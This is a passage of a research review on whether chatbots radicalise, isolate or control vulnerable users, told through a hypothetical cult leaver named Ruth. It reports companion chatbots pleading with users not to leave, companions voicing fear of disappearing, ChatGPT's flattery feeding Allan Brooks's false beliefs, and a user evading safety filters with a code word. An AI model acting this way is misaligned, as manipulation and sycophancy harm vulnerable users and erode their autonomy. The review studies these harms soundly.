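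The four conspiracy experiments did measure changes in people, but only over a few minutes. The participants were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and the models were instructed to persuade them. Together, the studies show that an AI can raise belief in falsehoods and that some chatbots endorse extreme ideas when users bring them up, but they do not show that ordinary use turns people into extremists.

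Researchers could test that without exposing anyone to new harm. They could recruit people who already discuss political grievances with a chatbot and randomly give half of them a version designed to calm such conversations, while the rest keep the ordinary one. After six months, they could ask everyone about their beliefs, the people they spend time with and any groups they have joined. If the ordinary version makes people more extreme, the two halves' answers should differ.

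### Attackers who used chatbots

Without such trials, much of the argument relies on individual attacks. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that tracks terrorist use of technology, has logged over 30 publicly known cases of people using AI as an "operational assistant" for terrorism, extremist violence or mass violence, and links these cases to more than 70 deaths. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes two cases from 2025. The man behind an explosion in Las Vegas that January had asked ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding the police. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months working with a chatbot on a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May.

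These cases are good evidence that attackers use chatbots, which is a reason to stop chatbots from helping them. But they are weak evidence that chatbots turn people into attackers, because a person who asks for help with a plan usually already has a motive. The number of such cases will also rise as more people use chatbots. If 40% of young men used a chatbot every week, about 40% of young attackers would have done so even if chatbots had no influence on them.

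A few cases raise the harder question of whether a chatbot can give someone a motive. In 2021 a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor had a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika. Dukić and colleagues say he came to see the chatbot as an angelic being guiding his destiny and the killing as a moral act. The chatbot never openly advocated terrorism, but it kept affirming him. The New Republic argues that chatbots can push vulnerable people towards radicalisation in the first place, citing the more recent Gavalas case, which is the subject of a lawsuit over Google's Gemini. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and a transcript in which a chatbot encourages a delusion cannot by itself show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

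According to a GNET article, radicalisation by chatbot is "exceedingly rare", though far more likely than someone turning violent after watching the film *Taxi Driver*. This seems a fair reading of the cases so far, but nobody knows how many people become more extreme with a chatbot's help and never attack anyone. To judge a chatbot's role in a single case, investigators would need the full conversation history and evidence of the person's earlier beliefs. The evidence for a causal role is much stronger if violent ideas appear in the chatbot's answers before they appear in the person's messages than if the person already held them.

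Before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT. Dukić and colleagues point out that the ban left the shooter free to use other AI systems, and argue that OpenAI missed a chance to offer help that might have prevented the attack. They may be right, but no study has tested whether a chatbot can talk someone out of an attack.

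## Do companion chatbots make people dependent or isolated?

Even a chatbot that never endorses a false or extreme idea could harm Ruth if she spent her evenings with it instead of with people. She might lose touch with others, or become unable to get through an evening without it. Randomised trials give the best evidence on whether this happens, though most last only a few weeks. Surveys that follow users for a year cover a longer period, but make it harder to tell cause from effect.

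### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a four-week experiment that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. All 981 participants used a chatbot, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence, which meant relying on the chatbot for comfort so much that a person felt distressed without it or neglected other people.

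*do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's summary of the research, reports that the way people were assigned to use a chatbot made no significant difference. Those assigned to have personal conversations with an engaging voice did not end up detectably lonelier or more attached than those assigned to type about neutral subjects. However, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more.

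This second result is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to chat. Those who chatted longest may already have had emptier evenings, or been having a worse month. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

### Adding AI and taking it away

A much larger French trial did include people who carried on as usual. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Compared with the other half, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) adds that the trial had 12,365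 participants and that those who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant but spent less time in person with friends and family.

This is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with AI can isolate people, but it has limits. A trial with about 6,000 people in each group can detect a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), so a clear effect may still be small. The comparison group also had no daily task, and going over one's problems every day in a paper diary might lower mood too. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

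UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen new student, some chatted with an AI designed to be a supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell only among those who texted a person, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

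Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks for about half of the participants and for one day for the rest. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, but the difference was small, at a tenth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, someone from the two-week group would be less lonely than someone from the one-day group about 53 times in 100. People in the two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, although their general mood did not improve. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the ban ended, among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

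About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for work and other practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared dealt with relationships or personal reflection, so they were not companion users. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% described little or no change and nearly as many described an improvement. About 8% mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI, so a chatbot can take the place of other people even for users who don't treat it as a friend.

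Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel better. The researchers made everyone stop for a day partly to reduce this problem, but a two-week break probably raises expectations more than a one-day break. The heaviest daily users gained no more from stopping than the others, although they should have gained most if the hours spent chatting caused the loneliness. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, perhaps because they had built AI into more of their routines.

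Two smaller trials used the companion chatbot Replika. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for 21 days. They found that Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, but the trial was so small that it could easily have missed an effect several times the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

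The other trial is the longest and the most favourable. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly assigned 120 severely lonely Chinese college students to use Replika or to rely on ordinary support, such as counselling services and mental health events. The Replika users were less lonely after one, three and five months. They were also less socially anxious and more confident with other people. This is relevant to Ruth, who may also be very lonely when she leaves. But the Replika users followed a detailed plan of conversations, psychological assessments and study help, while the comparison group could ignore the services on offer. They also probably knew which treatment the researchers hoped would work.

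The French trial is better evidence of what happens when ordinary adults start confiding in AI every day, but its results apply less well to people who are already very lonely. Lu and Guo's trial is too small, and its groups too unevenly matched, to settle the question for them.

### Relief in a quarter of an hour

Over much shorter periods, chatbots can ease loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues tested this in several experiments with chatbots they had built (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024). A session of about 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help.

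In a week-long experiment that 922 people completed, those who talked to a chatbot were significantly less lonely afterward than the control group on four of the seven days. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's performance did. Moen also cites an earlier pooled analysis of 14 studies, in which conversational programs moderately reduced loneliness, though most of the studies were tiny and at high risk of bias.

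The Canadian students got no such benefit from their AI friend, but the two studies measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt straight after a chat, while the Canadian team asked how lonely they were after two weeks. A chatbot could relieve loneliness after every chat without reducing it in the long run, and the relief may even let someone put off dealing with the cause.

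### How a chat can help every night and still do harm

Suppose Ruth has just moved into her sister's spare room, and her usual loneliness is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. A chat with an AI lowers her loneliness by 10 points until she falls asleep. An evening with other people permanently lowers her usual level by half a point, because acquaintances slowly become friends. Without a chatbot, she goes out twice a week because staying in is miserable, but having one makes staying in bearable, so she goes out only once.

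| Weeks since she left | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot, before the evening chat | With a chatbot, after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 10 | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 26 | 44 | 57 | 47 |

A researcher who tested Ruth before and after a chat on any evening of those six months would find a 10-point benefit. Yet by week 26, she is lonelier after the chat than she would have been without a chatbot. She would have trouble noticing this because each chat helps and she is less lonely than when she arrived. A researcher could detect the loss only by comparing her with similar people who had no chatbot.

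These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the chatbot helped her practise small talk and she went out three times a week, her usual level would fall to 31 by week 26. In the long run, the chatbot's effect on how often she goes out matters more than the 10 points of relief. The French trial suggests that people who talk to AI more tend to see others less, while Lu and Guo's students became more confident socially.

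### Lonely people choose chatbots

Most of the evidence on long-term use comes from surveys, where it is hard to tell whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek out chatbots. CRÉDOC (2026), a French institute that studies living conditions, found that 23% of people under 40 had an AI as a friend, romantic partner or source of psychological support. This was more common among people who were in distress or felt lonely.

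A pattern like this can appear even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Imagine 1,000 people, 200 of them very lonely. Half of the very lonely people become heavy chatbot users, compared with a tenth of the other 800. That makes 180 heavy users, 100 of whom (56%) are very lonely. Among the remaining 820 people, another 100 (12%) are very lonely. Heavy users are therefore more than four times as likely as the others to be very lonely.

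Following the same people over time helps show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). The participants lived in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people used chatbots more for company, they tended to become lonelier later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

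Both processes may occur, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. Even a year of surveys cannot rule out a third cause. If Ruth left her group in March, she might start talking to a chatbot in April and feel loneliest in June, once the relief of leaving had worn off. The surveys would show chatbot use followed by loneliness, but leaving the group would have caused both.

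Studies of Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, mentors or romantic partners, have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users who had few social ties and sought emotional support from the chatbots. The study compared users at one point in time, so their low well-being may have preceded their chatbot use.

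Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the same Stanford laboratory, surveyed 1,182 people for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots and described the relationship both times, 173 mentioned companionship in the first survey and 217 in the second. People who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them a year later. This fits the idea that a casual habit can grow into an attachment.

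People who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey also spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. These links were weak. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive was linked, through less time with others, to well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so people who were already unhappy may have withdrawn from others and then turned to the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

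HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) reports on a quasi-experiment that tried to deal with selection in another way. Researchers could not assign people to use AI companions at random, so they matched Reddit users who had taken them up with similar users who had not, and compared how the two groups' posts changed. Companion users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts afterwards, though those interviewed also described comfort and a chance to rehearse conversations. Matching can only account for what the posts reveal. A man whose wife has just left him may download a companion app weeks before he writes about her, and until then his posts would look like those of a man whose marriage was fine.

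The surveys fairly consistently link heavy use with isolation, but they don't establish how much of the isolation chatbots cause. The trials suggest that chatbots cause some of it, probably a small amount for the average user over a few weeks. A small average effect could still hide serious harm to a few people. Moen describes an analysis by OpenAI staff of more than three million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence.

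### When the chatbot is unavailable

Someone can depend on a chatbot without feeling lonely, so a lower loneliness score doesn't show that the chatbot is harmless. The review *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that sorted companion users into types, including "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. Ruth might have fitted that description when she lived in the group's house. She had company at every meal and was probably less lonely than in her first months in town, but she could not have managed a week on her own.

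Dependence is easier to see when the chatbot stops working. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied a community of more than two million Reddit users who discuss AI companions. During outages, some members described "symptoms of withdrawal", including anxiety and depression, according to the news report *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*.

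These posts show that some users suffer when they lose access, but not how many, because users who weren't upset had no reason to post. Being upset for an evening doesn't prove dependence either, since many people would also be upset if their phone stopped working while they were talking to a friend. It would be more worrying if users were still distressed days later, or had nobody else to turn to.

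The institute also surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that about a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. They mostly used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, followed by voice assistants such as Alexa. Most are presumably occasional users who would barely notice an outage, but dependence, where it occurs, need not involve an app sold as a companion.

A permanent change to a companion chatbot can hurt more than an outage. *Irresponsible Counselors* summarises a study of Replika users who had found their chatbot intimate, understanding and always present, and who felt intense loss when the company abruptly altered or ended the relationship. A friend who moves away can still ring, and people who knew a friend who died can share the grief, but when someone's chatbot changes overnight, their friends may not understand the loss.

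### Just after leaving a group

None of these studies tested people who had just left a controlling group. A chatbot could be either more useful or more risky for them than for most participants, because their circumstances are different.

The French participants who started talking to AI already had friends and family they could see less often. In her first week out, Ruth has her sister and hardly anyone else. If her sister works nights, a chatbot may only fill hours Ruth would otherwise spend alone, and a few hours of relief could keep her from going back to the house for company. The risk that it will take time away from other people grows as she begins to meet them. A new acquaintance may stop inviting her after she declines twice, while an established friendship can survive a few missed dinners.

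The evidence on isolated people is mixed. Moen describes a study that surveyed 1,200 Chinese college students three times, about eight weeks apart. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later, but only among students who already had strong support from people. It also predicted more anxiety about social situations. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) reports on a paper by three researchers in Singapore who argue that AI companions could deepen social inequality, because the people who most need human support are the most exposed to harm. However, Lu and Guo's severely lonely students improved over five months. Their trial was randomised, unlike the survey, but the students also had a structured plan and classmates around them, and Ruth would have neither if she simply downloaded an app.

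The closest comparison may be the new students in Canada, who had also just left a familiar social world. They did better texting a stranger than talking to a supportive AI, which suggests that Ruth might gain more from a weekly message from another former member than from a chatbot. But the researchers had found each student a partner, at a university full of people looking for friends. Somebody would have to find Ruth a former member to write to, and choose carefully, because her last group also began with kind strangers.

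Whom Ruth asks even practical questions could affect how isolated she is. After two years in the house, she may not know how to renew her registration as a dental nurse or how much rent people now pay. If she asks a former colleague, they may end up having lunch, whereas ChatGPT answers at once and she doesn't have to explain where she has been. In the first weeks that privacy may be what she needs, especially if she is ashamed. But if she still takes every question to the chatbot six months later, she will have missed many chances to talk to people.

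If the chatbot disappears, a recent leaver also has more to lose than a user who has many friends to turn to. Ruth has already lost her housemates, her work and her daily routine all at once. If she has made the chatbot her main confidant, a change in the company's software could put her through a similar loss.

Researchers could test this with people who contact support organisations after leaving a group. They might offer everyone a regular call from a former member, also give a chatbot to a randomly chosen half, and compare how often each half saw other people six months later. To detect an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found on loneliness, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each half, which is probably more than any of these organisations could recruit. If the effect were four times as large, about 100 in each half would be enough.

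For now, Ruth's sister can't rely on a study to judge whether the nightly chats are good for Ruth. She would learn more by noticing whether Ruth still goes out in the evening when someone invites her than by asking whether the chats make Ruth feel better, since they probably do.

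## When does a relationship with a chatbot become controlling?

Coercive control is about conduct, so whether a chatbot controls Ruth depends on how it, or the company behind it, treats her. She could talk to it every night without being under its control. The checklist for helpers covers isolation, dependence, restricted information and punishment for leaving. The evidence is best on leaving, because researchers can say goodbye to a chatbot and see how it responds.

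### Saying goodbye

A retention tactic is a message or feature that makes a user less likely to end a conversation or close an account. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked for such tactics in six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four rounds and then say it was leaving, and they collected 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user there. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is a wellness app whose maker is legally committed to a public benefit as well as profit.

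Many users never see these replies because they close the app without saying goodbye. In three collections of conversations, only 11.5% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye. But the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations, so the most involved users are probably the most likely to see these replies.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

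| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Further messages they sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads with the user to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

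All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The pleading reply ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") was the least effective and made many people want to quit. The hint about one more thing was the most effective, and it made people no more eager to quit than the neutral reply did. A company therefore has a commercial reason to use the tactic that users are least likely to resent.

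Some people kept writing out of curiosity and others out of anger or politeness, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

Even the most effective tactic delayed people by only 82 seconds on average, and they lost nothing by leaving. Ruth's group could take away her bed, her work and her friends. A chatbot that pleads with her pressures her, but it doesn't punish her in that way.

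The pressure might be stronger in a longer relationship. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually depends on closeness, and the participants had known the companion for 15 minutes. Ruth has spent two years learning that leaving brings disaster, so she may find "Please don't leave" harder to ignore. After the experiment, one participant wrote on Reddit that the reply reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left.

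### Closing the account

Chatbot apps can also try to retain users who are deleting their accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, CHI 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. It also documented a pop-up that Character.AI displayed when a user began to delete an account. The pop-up asked whether the user was sure, and warned that they would lose their characters and chats, along with "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together".

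Some of this warning is fair, because deletion is permanent and users should know what they will lose, but a simple notice could have told them that. The word "we" makes closing an account feel like leaving a partner, and one Reddit user found it manipulative for that reason. The user suspected that the company wanted children to get upset and change their minds at the last moment.

In Neuroscience News' *The Rise of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior researcher, blames deliberate design decisions by some companies. That charge is reasonable for the pop-up, which somebody at Character.AI presumably wrote or approved. It is harder to prove for the goodbyes, because De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether those came from developers' instructions or from the way the models were trained, and because on some apps other users create the characters.

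Many of the people Shen and colleagues studied had trouble leaving, though the researchers did not measure whether the pop-up stopped anyone. Of the 197 posts that reported symptoms, 45 described failed attempts to cut down and 38 described distress when the person could not use the chatbot. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still could not stop. People discussed simply cutting down or quitting in 28 posts, and called it helpful in 13 of them.

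Finding something else to do seemed to work better. Of 19 posts about hobbies or alternatives such as writing and gaming, 18 called them helpful. Among people who tried spending more time with others, it helped all four who were attached to a companion chatbot but none of the three who mainly used chatbots for role play. The numbers are small, and people who quit easily have little reason to post about it. Still, the results fit what former members of groups say, that leaving is easier when you have somewhere else to go.

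### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years to ask whether his dog would survive eating shepherd's pie and to get diet tips. In May 2025 he asked it about pi. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), the conversation moved to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world.

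Brooks was sceptical at first. He pointed out that he had not finished high school, and ChatGPT answered that this gave him a unique perspective. It then told him that his mathematics could break encryption. He came to think that he had uncovered a message from aliens, and that ChatGPT was sentient because their mathematics had freed it from its rules.

Brooks had come to see his best reason for doubt as another reason to believe. Ruth's group also has an answer to every doubt, but it makes the doubter feel ashamed. ChatGPT made Brooks feel gifted, and praise may be harder than shame to recognise as pressure.

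The information Brooks got from ChatGPT was badly one-sided, but nothing in his account suggests that ChatGPT discouraged him from asking anyone else. He contacted government authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them about the danger to encryption, and began to doubt the claims when nobody answered. He then took them to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. Ruth, by contrast, would have had to hide a search like that or confess it on Thursday.

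When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real. The model may just have been agreeing with him again, so this is not very reassuring, even though few gurus would concede so quickly. Brooks had suicidal thoughts and felt deeply ashamed. He is now in therapy and says he had no history of mental health problems.

James, an upstate New York man identified in the report by his middle name, also came to believe that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI, and hid the plan from the company in case it shut the chatbot down. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project, but not how completely he believed in it. Neither man describes ChatGPT telling him to avoid his friends. James became isolated instead because the people around him did not know what he was thinking and so could not question it.

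James was still planning his rescue when he read about Brooks in *The New York Times* and recognised himself within a few paragraphs. Exit counsellors often bring a former member to a meeting, hoping the current member will react the same way.

He then joined the Human Line, a peer support group that Brooks had helped to found. It has about 200 members, some recovering from experiences like theirs and others worried about a relative or friend. They talk on Discord, a chat platform, through text channels and weekly audio calls. Another founder, Etienne Brisson, began by messaging about 25 people who had posted on Reddit. Around ten replied, and six of those replies involved a death or a stay in hospital. Brisson had sought out such stories, so this shows how serious such experiences can be but not how common they are.

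Members find it useful that other people disagree with them and take time to answer. Families can find the meetings painful, especially when someone who has only just stopped using a chatbot still speaks of it with reverence. Dex, another founder, lost his marriage after his wife said she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He had hoped the group would help him reach her, but no longer does. The moderators tell members that the group does not replace therapy.

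### What families and states allege

Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025 as part of a group of cases alleging that ChatGPT had caused mental health crises and deaths. OpenAI called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told NPR that they were improving how their chatbots respond to people seeking emotional support and were consulting mental health experts.

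The most direct allegations of isolation came from families who sued Character.AI. State officials later said these suits alleged that its chatbots had psychologically manipulated and isolated children, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records. The best-known case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia alleged that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI and the other defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred her claims and that the app was not a product under liability law. Google, which Garcia also sued, argued that it had not made or distributed the app, and that investing in a company did not make it responsible for the company's conduct.

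In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties then settled, and the case ended without a trial in October 2026. The defendants' main arguments concerned the law, so the court never examined whether the chatbot had drawn the boy away from his family. No court has found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

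Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users, prolongs their use and builds dependency. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for users of different ages and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

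A trial could establish what a chatbot said to a teenager more easily than how it affected him. A transcript would show whether the chatbot had disparaged his parents or urged him to confide in them, but not whether it had caused the family's estrangement, since he may already have been fighting with them.

### A company in place of a leader

Ruth's teacher wants things from her, such as her work and loyalty, and can use other people to get them. A chatbot has no such will. It cannot wait outside her sister's flat or turn her friends against her, and she can close it without losing her home or job. These differences matter because much of the fear in a controlling group comes from what other people will do to someone who leaves. Someone who keeps reinstalling an app may find it hard to give up, but nobody is forcing them to open it again.

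The company, however, does have a will and interests. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) argues that AI businesses gain by holding users' attention for longer and getting them to reveal more about themselves. But a company benefits from long conversations only if they bring in enough from subscriptions, advertising or other sales to cover its computing costs. Claypool puts the average daily use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes, yet its maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) explains in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that one reason was that the platform cost more to run than it brought in.

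The bankruptcy also showed how much power a company has over people who confide in its chatbots. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced that it would shut down the platform if it found no suitable buyer. Users who had kept their accounts to preserve "the memories we have together" could still have lost them.

Character.AI also proposed to sell the account information and chat logs of about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors, and 42 state attorneys general opposed this. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On 2 December it named a winning bidder. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal covers the platform, its models and the 21 million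 accounts. The $24.7 million price is about $1.18 per account. The sale still had to go before a court that month.

Ruth at least knew who was listening when she confessed on Thursdays. Character.AI's users confided in what felt like a private conversation, but they cannot choose who will own the record of it. They could delete their accounts or download their data during the sale. There is no evidence that the company used anyone's chats to shame or threaten them, as a group's leaders can do with confessions. But a future owner would have the same chats, and users would have to trust its intentions too.

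### Who steers whom?

A company can also change a companion overnight. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people felt that their companion had become a stranger. OpenAI later restored the old model for paying users. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied how people responded. They interviewed 13 people, surveyed 43 and analysed nearly 42,000 Reddit posts and comments. Most interviewees had begun by using a chatbot for work, writing or role play, and none had set out to form a romantic relationship with one.

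These people resisted the change. Many had written standing instructions for the companion's behavior and kept long documents of shared memories. After an update, they repeated familiar phrases to bring back its old manner. One wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering the safety rules. Others copied their instructions and memories to Claude, Grok or Gemini, and one moved the companion to a model on a home computer. Members of Ruth's group had no such ways to change or recreate their teacher.

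The survey respondents thought they had more influence over the relationship than the AI company did, and that their friends and family had the least. That could be a sign of isolation, or the respondents may just consider the relationship private, as many couples do. One woman told her adult children that she used AI for business. Others said their companion had made them more sociable or helped them treat their families better.

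Some companions also seemed to steer their users. They resisted ending conversations, asked people to keep records of the relationship, or expressed a fear of disappearing. This behavior often strengthened the bond and probably encouraged some people to move their companion elsewhere. People who worked hard to save a companion may have been making a free choice, responding to a retention tactic, or both.

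One participant left her religion and attributed the decision to her chatbot companion's influence. The companion had also told her that it was afraid of disappearing. When her husband asked her to end the relationship with it, she refused, telling him that she loved the companion in a different way and that her love for it took nothing away from him. Whether she was freer after leaving her religion depends on how it had treated her and whether she could have ended the relationship with the companion if she had wanted to.

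Lee and colleagues recruited mainly from communities that welcome these relationships, so people who felt trapped had little reason to join. Shen and colleagues searched for people who felt addicted, which left out those who were content. The two studies show that both experiences exist, but not which is more common.

### Is this coercive control?

Some relationships with chatbots clearly have elements of control. Some users cannot cut down although they want to, and several apps have put emotional pressure on people who say goodbye. Brooks's conversations show that a chatbot can also feed someone a false belief and turn their doubts into support for it. But none of these cases involves a ban on outside information or a punishment that follows people after they leave, and much of the control in Ruth's group comes from these two things.

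Whether chatbots isolate their users is still in dispute. Families allege that they do, but no court has tested the claim. Trials and surveys link personal use of chatbots to spending less time with people, which can happen without anybody trying to cut the user off.

Whether control requires intent is also debatable. The checklist leaves intent out, but intent matters when deciding whom to blame, and the company is a better candidate for blame than the chatbot.

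A relationship with a chatbot can reasonably be called controlling when the chatbot repeatedly works against decisions the user has already made. If Ruth stays up late because she likes the conversation, she may regret it in the morning, but the chatbot hasn't controlled her. If she says she is going out to dinner and the chatbot pleads with her to stay, it is manipulating her. If it does this every time, and also tells her that her sister doesn't understand her, it is beginning to behave like the group she left.

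The relationship would be much more clearly controlling if her teacher ran the chatbot, because the teacher could decide what it told her, read the doubts she shared with it, and throw her out of the house if she closed it.

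## Which design features separate help from control?

Suppose Ruth can choose between two chatbots built on the same language model. The first answers her questions about the teacher, gives her a support service's number and says goodnight. The second tells her it missed her today. Their developers made different decisions about what the model should say, what the company stores and what counts as success.

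The table compares the main decisions. "Randomised" means researchers assigned people by chance to different versions of a chatbot or message. "Observational" means they compared people or chatbots as they found them. "Reasoned" means the case rests on argument or experience with human helpers.

| Feature | More likely to help | More likely to control | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Says at the start what it is for and who runs it | Hides its aim | Randomised for persuasion, reasoned for control |
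| Evidence or warmth | Answers her reasons with facts she can check | Offers affection in place of an answer | Randomised |
| Sessions | A few, with a purpose and an end | Daily and open-ended | Partly randomised, partly observational |
| Memory | Keeps what she wants it to keep | Uses her history to draw out more | Randomised, with small effects |
| Persona | Speaks as a program | Claims feelings and experiences | Randomised |
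| Disagreement | Offers other points of view | Agrees with whatever she says | Randomised |
| Goodbye | Lets her go in a friendly way | Pleads, or hints at one more thing | Randomised |
| Outside relationships | Helps her reach people she trusts | Runs them down or takes their place | Reasoned |
| Handover | Gives her a named service and explains it | Keeps her talking | Observational |
| Transcripts | She knows who can read them and can delete them | Others read them without her knowledge | Reasoned |
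| Measure of success | What she can do without it | Time spent and return visits | Reasoned |

### Purpose and evidence

Hiding a chatbot's aim can make it more persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot, and those who first read that it aimed to persuade them were persuaded less. A similar announcement in *Just the Facts* made no clear difference. A service for Ruth should state its aim even if that makes it less persuasive, because she might not trust another helper if she discovered that it had hidden its aim.

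*Just the Facts* also supports favoring evidence over warmth, because the dialogue had much less effect without facts. Facts also leave Ruth less dependent on the chatbot, since she can check a court record or a company's accounts elsewhere but can't check whether a chatbot cares about her.

### Turning the warmth up and down

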